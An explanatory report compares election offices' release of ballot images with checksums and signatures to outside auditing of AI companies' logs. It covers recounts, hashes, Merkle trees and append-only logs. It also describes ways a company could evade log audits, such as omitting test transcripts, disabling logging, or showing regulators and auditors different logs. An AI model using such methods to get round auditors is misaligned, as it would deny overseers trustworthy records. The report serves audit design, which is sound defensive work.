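# Published ballot images with checksums as a precedent for third-party access to AI system logs

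## What does an election office release, and why compare it with AI logs?

In most of the United States, people vote on paper, and a machine scans and counts the ballots. The scanner saves a picture of each ballot, called a ballot image, and some election offices publish every image from an election so that anyone can redo the count. In Humboldt County, California, volunteers also attach a digital signature to the files so that anyone who receives a copy can tell whether it has been altered. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep logs of how they train, test and run their systems. An outsider who wants to check a company's claims about a system is in much the same position as a voter who doubts a count, because the organization under scrutiny holds the evidence. Election offices have years of experience, some of it bad, in releasing copies of such evidence, and that experience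 may be useful in deciding how to give outsiders access to AI logs.

### One ballot, from paper to total

*Humboldt County Elections Integrity It's Okay to Vote!* describes how Humboldt County, on California's north coast, processes a mailed ballot. The report comes from the county's Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that inspects local government. The jury watched the November 2022 election, in which 48,741 people voted. Election staff first compare the signature on the envelope with one on file. Two workers then take the ballot out, under supervision and with the envelopes face down, and from that point nothing should connect the paper to the voter. In a locked room, a scanner takes an image of the ballot and tallies its votes. The computers in that room have no internet connection, so after the polls close officials carry the results on a flash drive to a separate machine and upload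 them to the state's website.

Scanning a ballot produces two records. The ballot image is a picture of the paper. The cast vote record lists the choices the voting system read from that ballot or, in the words of the El Paso County Clerk and Recorder's *Ballot Verifier* in Colorado, "what the system determined as votes." Deciding which marks count as votes takes a rule and sometimes human judgment. Georgia's scanners count a vote if the voter has filled in at least 10% of an oval, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and a panel of a Republican, a Democrat and a nonpartisan member settles unclear marks by majority vote. Anyone with the cast vote records can check that they add up to the published total, but they also need the images to check whether the marks were read correctly.

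A checksum, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that someone makes from a file with a private key. It shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since.

### The Humboldt County procedure

The Humboldt project began in response to distrust of voting machines. The Humboldt County Election Transparency Project (2008) named five founders in its first public description, including Carolyn Crnich, who ran the county's elections, and David Cobb, a former Green Party candidate for president. Mitch Trachtenberg, a local programmer, wrote the software without pay. The first run covered the roughly 30,000 ballots of the June 2008 election, and the elections office made the images available on three DVDs.

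The volunteers run every ballot through an ordinary high-speed office scanner that has no connection to the county's voting equipment. In the same pass, the scanner prints a number on each ballot so that anyone who doubts an image can ask for the ballot it came from. A program then makes a digital signature for each batch of image files. The volunteers give copies of the files to anyone who wants them, and recipients can count the votes by eye or with any software, including the project's own open-source program. Trachtenberg reported in the North Coast Journal that Kevin Collins, a commercial fisherman and the group's informal leader, estimated that the work takes up to ten eight-hour days, with teams of two working four-hour shifts.

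Voters' privacy depends on steps taken before the volunteers start. The volunteers receive the ballots already shuffled out of the order in which people cast them, according to the Elections Transparency Project, the nonprofit that grew out of the original group. If a voter has made a distinguishing mark on a ballot, election staff first copy the votes onto a clean ballot.

"Checksum" is shorthand here for the signatures Humboldt published with its ballot images. When the November 2008 images went online, Trachtenberg (2008) announced a series of files of about one gigabyte each, with signatures made using a free program called GNU Privacy Guard (GPG). A signature can help authenticate where a file came from, which the U.S. Election Assistance Commission warns a checksum alone cannot do. By the time the images went online, the volunteers' own count had already found 197 ballots missing from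 the official results.

Trachtenberg acknowledged that the project gets the ballots only after they reach the elections office, so any ballot lost before then would be missing from the images too. But unlike most other releases, the rescan is a second record of the same paper, made by different people on different equipment. Elsewhere the public usually gets the images that the voting system itself produced. A signature on those images would protect the copies from tampering, but it would not reveal that a scanner had skipped a stack of ballots.

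### Who publishes, and on what terms

Los Angeles began renting tapes of its cast vote records to the public in the 1980s, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Implications of Making Ballot Images and Cast Vote Records Public* (2023). After the 2020 presidential election, requests for records overwhelmed election offices, and the center argued that offices could save work by publishing the records before anyone asked. For example, in April 2021 the El Paso County Clerk and Recorder (2021) offered the county's 2020 ballot images free to anyone who brought an external hard drive of at least 200 gigabytes, still sealed in its packaging. The county has since posted images and cast vote records on a website, using copies that staff transfer from the voting system on unused physical media.

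San Francisco releases more than most election offices. In a letter to the city's Elections Commission about a flaw in its data, University of Michigan computer scientist J. Alex Halderman noted that the city had published ballot images and cast vote records for all elections since 2019 (*Voter Privacy Flaw Affecting San Francisco's ImageCast Evolution Tabulators*, 2023). Each image comes with an explanation of how the system counted the marks on it. The city also posts the scanners' transaction logs, which record the machines' internal operations during the election (San Francisco Department of Elections, *Safeguarding Critical Election Infrastructure*). Of everything election offices publish, these logs are the most similar to the logs an AI company keeps.

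The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 974* (2024) requires the secretary of state to post ballot images online through a statewide program, nominally a pilot. The images were already public records, but people had to buy them from county offices, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported when the bill was in committee. The scans must have a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch, or 600 for absentee ballots, or the highest that the certified voting system allows. The first images are due by 5 p.m. on the second Friday after election day, and later ones follow through certification. The act also provides for a trial audit in which software reads the printed words on each image and ignores any QR code or bar code. This matters because Georgia voters choose on a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and the words are the part they can check.

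The result is the Ballot Image Library, which goes back to the 2024 presidential primary. The Georgia Secretary of State hosts it, and counties upload the images. Practice seems looser than the statute, because the Secretary of State asks visitors to allow counties time to upload after they certify an election. A county that has not yet uploaded does not appear in the list, so a visitor who downloads everything available may be missing some counties' images.

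The Santa Fe County Clerk in New Mexico offers *Ballot Verifier*, where anyone can view and download ballot images and cast vote records from elections since November 2024. The clerk invites the public to use it to run a "citizen count." Before that, residents had to go through a district court to see ballots. This release also has a gap, which the clerk discloses, because the 2024 general election set does not yet include 1,214 ballots that staff tallied by hand. The company Civera sells a tool of the same name, and its *Ballot Verifier Presentation* features the largest county in Idaho and the third-largest in Texas. The tool recounts the cast vote records live and shows its totals beside the official report.

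Mark Lindeman of the election technology group Verified Voting told Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, that some states do not allow the release of these records at all. Georgia is limiting release in 2026 because a software flaw makes it possible to work out the order in which people cast their ballots. The secretary of state's office has told counties to forward requests for certain records, and it will redact the records or refuse the requests. It is also working with a vendor to scramble the order of images and cast vote records before release. But according to the Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), the guidance is not binding, and State Election Board rules still require counties to hand the records over. The coalition's director and two other Georgians sued on November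 13 to stop VotingWorks, an organization that helps the state run its official audit, from accepting files that someone could trace to voters.

*Alameda County Settles Rift Over Voting Data, but Questions Remain*, in Government Technology, describes a California dispute over file formats. In October 2024, Secretary of State Shirley Weber directed county officials to release cast vote records only as PDFs. Software cannot easily extract data from a PDF, so even one that contains every vote can be nearly useless for recounting them. Alameda County's registrar, Tim Dupuis, at first followed the directive, citing the risk of felony charges under a new election law, though the law's author disagreed with that reading. After pressure from the county's supervisors, Dupuis agreed in November to release the records as JSON, a text format that programs can parse. Weber's office defended its caution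 as a way to protect ballot secrecy. An AI company could similarly hinder an auditor by sharing complete logs in a format that software cannot easily read.

### Which releases carry a checksum

Very few of these releases protect the image files themselves, as Humboldt's signatures do. San Francisco doesn't say that it hashes its ballot images. The City and County of San Francisco's *Election Security* describes applying SHA-512, a standard cryptographic hash (a checksum for which nobody can feasibly forge a match), to "all election results reports." Those reports may well include the cast vote records, which the San Francisco Department of Elections' *March 5, 2024 Presidential Primary Election Results Reporting Schedule* lists among the city's report formats. OSVTAC (2018), a city advisory committee on voting technology, mentioned SHA-512 for "downloadable election results files," but that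 was the year before the run of published images that Halderman describes, so it doesn't settle whether the images are covered.

Georgia's act doesn't require checksums, and neither the Ballot Image Library nor Santa Fe County's site advertises checksums. Two people who download the same Georgia images can hash their copies and compare the results, but they have no official hash to check them against. Ray Lutz's *Securing Digital Ballot Images to Enable Auditing* (2019) proposed hash values as part of a scheme to protect ballot images from malicious changes.

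Election offices do hash some of their audit paperwork. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Files for Download*, in California, gives a hash for the manifest, the inventory auditors use to find each batch of ballots. In December 2022, before 138 Georgia counties counted a random sample of ballots by hand, the state published a hash of the manifests and machine totals, as the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* recounts. If officials had published the totals themselves before the count, skeptics could have said that the people counting had a "number to hit." If officials had released nothing until afterward, skeptics could have said that they adjusted the totals to fit. The hash didn't reveal the totals, but officials could not change them later without producing a mismatch. A hash published or handed over early to bind its maker to a record disclosed later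 is called a commitment. It is probably a more useful precedent for AI logs than the published images, because it lets the record be locked in before it is disclosed.

### The same question for AI logs

An AI log is a record made while people train, test or use an AI system. A training record might show that on a certain day engineers restarted a training run from a saved copy of the model and added a new set of documents. A test transcript contains the full exchange between tester and model, for example when the tester asked for help breaking into a computer network. A user conversation could be a person's exchange with a chatbot about blood test results. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. When it repairs a fault in a program, it leaves a list of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the changes it saved.

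Suppose a company announces that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a test. That figure corresponds to the published vote total, and the transcripts behind it correspond to the ballots. An auditor, meaning an outside person or body that checks the company's claims against its records, would want to read the transcripts and score them again. The auditor would also want some assurance that the company had not edited or replaced transcripts after learning which ones were requested. A verified copy, whose hash matches a commitment the company made before the request, would give that assurance. Could auditors get verified copies of AI logs, and how much would they learn from them?

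The comparison with ballots is an analogy for now, and parts of it may not hold. Ballots from one election look much alike, and officials know roughly how many to expect because, in Humboldt, they check the number of ballots against the signatures on the polling-place roster. AI logs vary a great deal, and an outsider usually has no such list to check their number against. A Humboldt resident who distrusts an image can also ask to see the paper sheet with the same number. An AI test transcript normally has no paper original, and the company's own log may be the only record that the test took place.

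## What have recounts from ballot images found?

Recounts from ballot images have confirmed far more votes than they have corrected. The most instructive correction involved 197 ballots missing from Humboldt County's official results in 2008. The voting system had lost them without warning, and nobody could have relied on its log to find them.

### The missing batch in Humboldt County

The volunteers finished scanning the November 2008 ballots late on Sunday, November 30. By then they could see that they had scanned more ballots than appeared in the official results, Trachtenberg wrote that week. Trachtenberg counted the votes on the images with Ballot Browser, the project's open-source program, and traced the difference to precinct 1E-45. A single stack of ballots from that precinct was missing from the official results, but Trachtenberg thought the elections staff had done their work accurately.

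The fault was in the Global Election Management System (GEMS), tallying software from Premier Election Solutions, formerly called Diebold. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) explains how it worked. Staff scanned mailed ballots in batches called decks, and the software automatically named the first one "Deck 0." If an operator later closed and reopened the counting window, and then deleted another deck because of a problem with it, the software also deleted the votes from Deck 0 without alerting the operator. An operator could easily do both things in a normal day of scanning. The paper ballots were unaffected, so a second scan could recover the votes.

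According to a report by Debra Bowen, then California's secretary of state, Diebold had known about the error since at least October 2004, when it emailed customers a workaround. Before counting real ballots, the operator was to scan a "start" card and then immediately an "ender" card, and delete the resulting empty Deck 0. This kept the flaw from deleting votes. The email described the danger only vaguely, as an issue with sorting decks in some reports and "deleting other decks under certain conditions." Humboldt's chief election officer, who took the job in 2007, had never seen the email.

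Premier denied that it had kept quiet. A spokesman told Route Fifty that the company had repeatedly raised the problem in calls and at conferences, and had urged customers to upgrade to a corrected version. He said that only three counties in the country used the affected combination of software, and that they had obtained the state's permission to keep it. Even if all of that is true, the accuracy of Humboldt's count depended on each new official learning about an odd two-card procedure and performing it before every election.

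### The voting system's audit log

GEMS kept audit logs that were supposed to show what operators had done to the vote data. State investigators looking into Deck Zero found that the logs failed to record important events and that the software had "clear" buttons that let operators delete key records. Both faults violated federal standards, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Debra Bowen Withdraws State Approval of Premier Voting System* (2009). Bowen withdrew approval of that version of GEMS on March 31, 2009, and gave counties six months to stop using it. The other two counties with the software, San Luis Obispo and Santa Barbara, had reported no similar trouble in November.

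Kim Alexander, founder of the nonprofit California Voter Foundation, attended the state's March 17 hearing and described it in *SoS hearing reveals audit log unreliable in all GEMS versions* (kimalex, 2009). According to the post, Wired reporter Kim Zetter had interviewed Humboldt's registrar and obtained copies of the county's logs. The registrar had deliberately deleted some sets of ballots during the count, but the logs contained no trace of it. The "clear" button permanently erased log records without a warning or a request to confirm. Justin Bales, a Premier manager, told the hearing that the button was there because some counties wanted to empty an old election file and use it as a template for a new one.

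Premier had removed the button from the next version but had not fixed the missing entries. Bales acknowledged that every version of GEMS failed to log some events, and had done so since the company first wrote the software more than a decade earlier. At the time, more than 1,400 election districts in 31 states used GEMS. Alexander pointed out that vendors of paperless voting machines had promoted the audit log as their main safeguard. Those machines produced no paper record that officials could check instead. Alexander urged the state to widen its investigation and stressed the value of California's hand tally, in which officials count 1% of ballots, or 10% in close contests.

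Even a perfect copy of Humboldt's log would not have helped an outsider much, because the log did not record the deletions. The volunteers succeeded because they worked from the paper ballots, which GEMS could not alter. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who plans to audit an AI company from its logs alone. An AI system's logs can omit events for equally mundane reasons, such as an engineer never thinking to record a certain kind of action.

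### Reconciling the two counts

The 197 ballots accounted for only part of the difference between the two counts, because the volunteers' first tally had been 216 votes higher than the official one. Over the following weeks Trachtenberg and the registrar, Carolyn Crnich, kept comparing the figures, and on January 8, 2009, they issued a joint statement, which appears in Trachtenberg (2009), *independent count now available in CSV form*. The elections office also appeared to have scanned 57 ballots into GEMS twice, and the volunteers had scanned the fronts of 63 ballots twice, once upside down.

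These two mistakes nearly canceled out because each inflated one of the two ballot totals by a similar amount. For a contest on the front of the ballot, they would have changed the difference between the totals by only six. Two countywide totals can therefore agree closely while both are wrong. Finding such errors requires comparing smaller units, such as precincts or batches.

After both corrections, Ballot Browser's totals were still about 0.05% higher than the county's, or roughly one additional vote for every 2,000 chances to vote. Crnich and Trachtenberg believed much of this came from the two systems' different sensitivity to faint marks. No outcome changed. A difference of that size could matter in a very close race if it favored one candidate, but supporters of every candidate presumably make faint marks.

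*Efficient User-Guided Ballot Image Verification*, by Cordero, Ji and colleagues at two University of California campuses, later used the project's images of about 30,000 ballots from June 2008. It examined the 60,000 spaces for "yes" and "no" on one ballot measure, Proposition 98, and found that 150 (0.25%) were neither clearly filled nor clearly empty. That was a different election, but it suggests that doubtful marks are common enough to explain the 0.05%.

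Their method lets a person check hundreds of ballots at a glance. The software lines up the images of all the ballots a program has classified as, say, "yes" votes and makes two composites. In one, each point takes the darkest value from any ballot, so a stray mark on a single ballot shows up. In the other, each point takes the lightest value, so a mark shows up only if every ballot has it. For a stack of 800 supposed "yes" votes, the light composite had ink in the "yes" space, which meant that all 800 voters had marked it. The dark composite showed an arrow, what looked like someone's initials and a hesitation mark in the "no" space. The user could then look for the few ballots with those marks. The method made human checking about ten times as efficient.

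Cordero and colleagues also warned against relying too much on a second program. If two programs both detect votes by measuring the darkness inside a space, and a voter puts most of the ink outside it, both will record a blank and their agreement will look like confirmation. A person looking at the image would see the vote. The researchers also assumed that the images were authentic and that none were missing. This was a reasonable way to limit their study, but it leaves out the problem the volunteers had found in Humboldt.

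### Georgia's statewide audit

Georgia has since carried out a much larger check. After the election of November 4, 2025, the state hired the company Enhanced Voting to recount every ballot from its image. According to *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2025), the company processed 1,581,539 images from all 159 counties and checked all 1,032 contests, 1,029 of them local. Counties began uploading files shortly after election day, and the audit was complete by November 19, two days before the state certified the results. Every contest had the same winner in both counts.

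About 99% of the ballots came from Georgia's touchscreen machines. The state's scanners had counted the QR codes on these ballots, while the audit software read the printed words, so the audit tested whether the two agreed. On the 16,909 hand-marked ballots, the software looked for filled ovals. It then compared its results with the official totals for each batch and with the cast vote record for each ballot.

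The software could not handle 1,364 of the images (0.086%) without human help. Some had a black line down the page, often from dirt on the scanner's glass. One county had printed 1,446 ballots without the title of a contest, so voters saw only the words for "yes" and "no," which caused more reading failures than usual. County officials looked at the difficult images and decided how each person had voted, and the company's auditors reviewed their decisions.

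In the end, 14 ballots had discrepancies. On 11 hand-marked ballots, the county's reviewers interpreted the voter's intent differently during the audit than in the original count. Two printed ballots had partly illegible text, in one case because the printer had cut it off. On the remaining ballot, in Wilkinson County, the text did not match the cast vote record.

The discrepancy rate was far higher for hand-marked ballots, at about one in 1,500, than for printed ones, at about one in 520,000. Georgia's audit of the images from its June 16, 2026, runoff again confirmed the results, and The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) attributes every error to hand-marked ballots. In the 2025 audit, at least, all 11 discrepancies on hand-marked ballots arose because people judged the same marks differently, not because machines misread them.

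The total of 14 also depends on what the auditors counted as a discrepancy. Some counties record a vote for an unqualified write-in candidate as a blank, while others leave it as the voter wrote it. Wilson and colleagues therefore did not count the resulting differences between the official and audited totals for write-ins and blanks. This seems sensible because the differences came from inconsistent county practice and could not affect a winner, but a recount of the same images that included them would produce a larger total.

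The audit's most important finding, which is missing from its tables, is that the words on one ballot in Hall County did not match the votes the system had recorded for it. Because of that ballot, the official results understated the margin by two votes in each of two races for the state's Public Service Commission, as happens when a machine credits a vote to the wrong candidate. They also understated the margin on a local sales tax by one vote.

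Dominion, the maker of Georgia's voting system, adds a summary of the machine's reading to each ballot image. In Wilkinson County this summary matched the words on the ballot, and only the separate cast vote record was wrong. In Hall County both the summary and the cast vote record were wrong. The summary conflicted with the printed words in the same image file, and the file alone could not show which was right. The county took out the paper ballots and rescanned the batch. Wilson and colleagues state that only the original ballots could confirm what was on them, and they doubt that a hand count would have been precise enough to settle a difference of one vote.

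The rescan gave the correct totals, and officials recertified the results. The new official figures matched the audit, so the auditors no longer had a discrepancy to list and left Hall County's ballot out of the data. The county table lists zero for Hall County. As a result, the tables don't show the case in which the audit led officials to correct a count.

Georgia's audit shows that software can recount a whole state from images in about two weeks, but not that an ordinary citizen could do so. The state chose and paid the contractor. Counties gave it images, cast vote records and batch totals, received training in how to submit them, and answered questions about individual ballots. The contractor also had to assume that the counties were acting in good faith, and it noted in its report that the voting system did not sign the files and that an image audit cannot replace checks of the paper.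 An auditor that an AI company hires and supplies with logs would be in a similar position, and could find many honest mistakes. The volunteers in Humboldt were more independent because they made the images themselves.

### Ballots missing from the totals and ballots missing from the scan

Two recent mistakes left votes out of the results, but someone with a full set of ballot images could have seen only one of them.

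After the midterm election of November 3, 2026, Latah County in northern Idaho reported results that left out 2,342 ballots. Machines had already tabulated these early ballots, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results*. County officials noticed the omission while reviewing the results before the official canvass, when a county confirms its totals. A county commissioner said the missing votes were on a memory stick, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Latah County recount found insignificant*. They made up 13% of the 18,104 votes cast in the county.

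Idaho's secretary of state, Phil McGrane, ordered a recount of every ballot in Latah County. State staff oversaw the recount and no outcome changed, Pfannenstiel (2026) reported in *After North Idaho’s Latah County found 2,300 of unreported ballots, recount shows*. The recount was open to the public and ended on November 11. The closest result was a school levy in the town of Moscow, which needed 60% to pass and finished with 60.34%.

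A recount from images could have exposed this omission on election night. Anyone with an image of every tabulated ballot could have compared about 18,100 images with a reported total of fewer than 15,800 ballots and seen the discrepancy without reading any votes. But this assumes that the images reached the public by a different route from the totals. If the images of the early ballots had been on the same memory stick, and officials had published only what was in the main database, the images and the totals would both have been short by 2,342 and would have matched.

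A similar error in Seminole County, Georgia, in the same week had a more alarming effect. Staff had not uploaded the results from one memory card. Once they did, the Republican incumbent in a state House race, Gerald Greene, went from 58 votes behind to 262 ahead, as Gibbs reported. By November 8 state officials had announced an investigation, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The clue was that about 388 more people had checked in to vote on election day than there were ballots in the reported totals. Poll workers had recorded those check-ins separately from the scanners' results, so the missing card did not affect them.

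In Humboldt County, 596 ballots from the statewide special election of November 4, 2025, never reached a scanner. Voters had put them in a drop box, and staff found them on May 4, 2026, still sealed in the locked box. The county had certified the election in early December without anyone noticing they were missing. The Humboldt County Office of Elections' *Oops* (2026) attributes the error to a miscommunication between election workers about whether they had fully emptied the box.

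No recount of scanned ballots could have revealed this, because the 596 ballots had no images or cast vote records and caused no mismatch between totals. Even a rescan by the volunteers, like the one that caught Deck Zero, would have missed them.

The same distinction applies to AI logs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 safety tests, saves all the transcripts and calculates its published refusal rate from only 900 of them. An auditor with the full set could spot the omission, as a recount could have in Latah County. If the company ran the other 100 tests with logging switched off, the auditor would receive 900 transcripts that matched the published figure. This would be true whether someone had turned off logging to hide bad results or had forgotten to turn it on.

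The 596 ballots could not have changed the statewide result. California law required the county to destroy the election's ballots six months after certification, which left about a month to act, so the county petitioned a court to let it count them. The court agreed. According to the Humboldt County Office of Elections' *Forgotten Ballots from November Election Will Be Counted After Court Order* (2026), the order gave the county until July 31 to issue a supplemental certification and destroy the ballots.

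The county's registrar, Juan Pablo Cervantes, told the North Coast Journal that such incidents are very rare and that one of the few comparable cases was in Butte County, California. In December 2020, after Butte County had published its certified results, 529 mailed ballots turned up in a locked drop box near Chico State University. A judge let the county count them. The extra votes could have defeated one ballot measure, but it still passed, by a slimmer margin. Humboldt now requires staff to confirm that each drop box is empty and to lock and tag it before the county finalizes its results.

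## What does a matching checksum prove?

Before auditors can look for missing records, they need to know that nobody has changed the ones they received. A cryptographic hash can show this with little computation, even for millions of records. But it only works if someone outside the organization had the hash before anyone inside had a reason to change the records.

### How a hash works

SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2002, is one of the most common hash functions. Its input can be any file, from a single word to an archive of ballot images. The function pads the file, adds the file's original length, and splits the result into 64-byte blocks. It starts with the same 32-byte running value for every file and mixes each block in turn into that value through 64 rounds of simple arithmetic. The running value after the last block is the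 hash. It is always 32 bytes long, and people usually write it as 64 letters and digits.

Because each step feeds the next, a change anywhere in the file affects the final hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The two words differ by only one bit as stored on a computer, but a one-bit change typically flips about half the bits of the hash. Someone who alters one vote in a file gets no hint from the new hash about how to restore the old one.

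Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but they are hard to find. The best known practical method for matching an existing file's hash is to try other files until one works, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. Finding any two files that match each other takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. Even that would take about 11 billion years on a machine that tried a billion trillion files a second.

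Cryptographers call two different files with the same hash a collision. Collisions are the greater worry when the organization under scrutiny makes the files. A company that could produce two test transcripts with the same hash, one flattering and one not, could hand over the hash and decide later which transcript to disclose. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256.

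### Error checks, hashes and signatures

The word "checksum" also covers much weaker tools. A ZIP file stores a four-byte value called a CRC-32 for each file inside it. The CRC-32 is good at catching accidental damage from a faulty disk or connection, but anyone who alters the file on purpose can adjust a few other bytes so that the CRC-32 stays the same. A match therefore means accidental damage is unlikely, but it gives almost no protection against tampering.

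A matching SHA-256 hash rules out both, as long as the hash used for comparison is correct. It doesn't identify who made the file, because anyone can compute the hash of any file.

To make a digital signature, a program hashes the file and combines the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then check that the keyholder signed exactly this file. But a signature doesn't stop the keyholder from signing a different version later, and both signatures will be valid.

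### A hash on the same website as the file

Suppose an election office posts ballot images and their hashes on one web page. An intruder or dishonest employee who replaces the images can compute new hashes and replace those too. Visitors who download the altered images will find that the hashes match. The hashes are then useful mainly for detecting corrupted downloads.

In 2008 Trachtenberg posted Humboldt's counting software and its signature on the same website. A signature is better than a bare hash because an intruder would not have the private key. But visitors would need to get the public key from somewhere else, or the intruder could replace the key along with the software and signature. The ballot images had stronger protection. A research center at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted them with their signatures, the volunteers planned to host them on another site, and Trachtenberg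 expected more sites to follow. Anyone who altered one copy would have had to alter the others to avoid detection, including copies people had already downloaded.

San Francisco's elections use a more formal separation between a file and its hash. California's secretary of state supplies the approved voting software and its hash. Before each election, according to the City and County of San Francisco, staff either reinstall the approved version or check the installed one against the state's hash. The city controls the machines but not the hash that the software has to match. Similarly, an outside body would need to hold the hash for an AI company's logs.

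### When a hash starts to bind its maker

Suppose a company runs a safety test on March 1 and gives an auditor the hash of the transcripts on April 1. If the hash matches later, the transcripts have not changed since April 1, but the company could have rewritten them during March. An internal record of a hash dated March 1 doesn't rule this out, because the company could have rewritten that too. Georgia's 2022 commitment to its machine totals was useful because the state published the hash before the hand count began.

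*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to prove when a document existed, for example in a dispute over who first had an idea for an invention. The customer sends a time-stamping service a hash instead of the document, so the service doesn't see the contents or have to store them. The service signs the hash along with the time, and links the certificates in a chain by including in each one some data from the previous customer's. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold.

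Haber and Stornetta also offered a version without a central service. A calculation based on the document's hash picks several people from a large group, all of whom must sign, so the document's owner cannot choose friends to do it.

Dating the hashes does not by itself stop a company from committing to several versions of a report. It could submit hashes of ten different reports on the same test and later disclose only the one it likes best. The recipient therefore needs to number the hashes and know in advance what each one should cover.

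### One hash for a million records

A single hash of a whole archive is compact, but an auditor needs the entire archive to check one record against it. The company could instead hand over a separate hash for every record. For the 1,581,539 ballot images in Georgia's 2025 audit, that list would take up about 51 megabytes. A Merkle tree lets the company hand over a single hash that an auditor can use to check one record without the entire archive or the full list of hashes.

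Suppose eight records have the hashes h1 through h8. Hashing these in pairs gives four new hashes, the first of which, h12, is the hash of h1 followed by h2. Hashing those four in pairs gives two, and hashing that last pair gives a single hash, called the root.

```
                   root
            /               \
        h1234               h5678
       /     \             /     \
     h12     h34         h56     h78
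     / \     / \         / \     / \
    h1 h2   h3 h4       h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and receives record 3. To prove that the record belongs to the set, the company also sends h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes record 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, record 3 was in the set when the company committed to it. The auditor needs only three hashes from the company for this check and does not see the other seven records.

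Doubling the number of images adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 images, too few for Georgia's set, but one with 21 levels can hold 2,097,152. Proving that an image belongs to the set therefore takes at most 21 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. An auditor who receives all the images can also rebuild the tree, and will get a different root if even one image is missing or altered.

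The proof also reveals a record's position in the tree, since the auditor has to know whether each sibling goes on the left or right. Election staff would therefore need to shuffle ballots out of voting order before building the tree.

### Logs that can only grow

Georgia's counties upload ballot images over several weeks, and an AI company adds to its logs all the time. Each addition changes the root. Someone who holds last week's root needs to know that this week's set still contains all the old records, unchanged and in the same places, with new ones only at the end. A log that grows only this way is called append-only.

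The same tree can show whether earlier records are still in place. Suppose the auditor received the root h1234 when there were only four records. The company then adds four more, announces the new root and sends the auditor h5678. The auditor hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four records are still in place. This is called a consistency proof, and it takes one hash here and usually a few more for other numbers of records.

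Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed such proofs for computer logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest and that auditors would keep demanding proofs. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a simple chain of hashes, but only 3 kilobytes with their tree of hashes. The scheme depends on the auditors' demands, because a company can rewrite its log without being caught if nobody asks it for proofs.

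Websites already depend on a system of this kind. A browser accepts a website as genuine partly because a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls a web address, has issued it a certificate. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates, including one for Google. The *Certificate Transparency* standard, by Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper (2013), describes how to record certificates in public append-only logs, so that website owners can look for ones they never requested. The operator of each log regularly signs its root, along with the number of certificates and the time.

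Consistency proofs do not prevent a log's keeper from showing different versions to different people. An AI company could maintain one log with 1,000 test transcripts for a regulator and another with 900 for an auditor. As long as the company only added entries to each log, the regulator and the auditor would both receive valid proofs, and they would discover the deception only if they compared roots. The 2013 standard relies on such comparisons but doesn't specify how to make them.

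Outside parties called witnesses can do the comparing. Each witness remembers the last root it accepted. When the company announces a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and, if the proof is valid, adds its own signature to the root. The witness sees only hashes, not the records. An auditor then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a company to get two conflicting roots approved. If three of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of three share at least one member, so the company might need to corrupt only that one witness. If four must sign, any two groups of four share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to cheat. But two witnesses with broken servers could then hold up the log.

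### Redacted records

Redaction changes a file and therefore its hash. If an election office blacks out a voter's signature on a ballot, the redacted image will not match a commitment to the original. The same happens if an AI company removes weapon-making instructions from a test transcript. Someone who can only compare hashes cannot tell a careful redaction from a dishonest edit.

One answer is to hash the released version separately. This lets people check that they all have the same redacted copy, but not that the redactions are the only changes. Somebody trustworthy would have to compare both versions to confirm that. Humboldt's volunteers avoid this problem by scanning the clean copies that staff make of distinctively marked ballots, but the public has to trust the staff to copy the votes correctly.

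A company can also hash a record field by field. In a transcript, the date, the model's version, the request, the response and the tester's name could each have their own hash, and these hashes would form a small Merkle tree. To withhold the name, the company sends the name's hash in place of the text. The auditor can still compute the root, which confirms that the other four fields are original and that the fifth existed. But the company has to decide on the fields before committing. If a user types a home address in a long message that is hashed as one field, the company can't remove the address without withholding the whole message. The hashes also don't show whether a redaction was justified.

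### Records short enough to guess

A hash can reveal the data it was made from, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. A cast vote record for a single ballot measure has three likely values (yes, no or blank), and anyone who has its hash can try all three. Twenty such measures have about 3.5 billion combinations, which a powerful graphics card can hash in seconds. A tester's name or a phone number can be guessed the same way, so hashing each field separately can expose what the company meant to withhold.

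The company can prevent this guessing by adding a long random value to each field before hashing it. If the value is 32 bytes long, someone who guesses "yes" would also have to find the random value to confirm the guess. The company keeps the value secret and discloses it only with the field. It still cannot change its answer later, because finding another combination of text and random value with the same hash remains infeasible.

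Each field needs its own random value. If a company used one value for every field, it would reveal that value with the first disclosure, and anyone could then guess what the other fields contained. Identical fields would also have identical hashes, which would show that the same person had run two tests even if the company withheld the name. If the company lost the random values, it could no longer prove what the fields had contained.

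### Have AI systems weakened hash functions?

So far, no published finding weakens SHA-256 or related hash functions in practice, although AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography during 2026.

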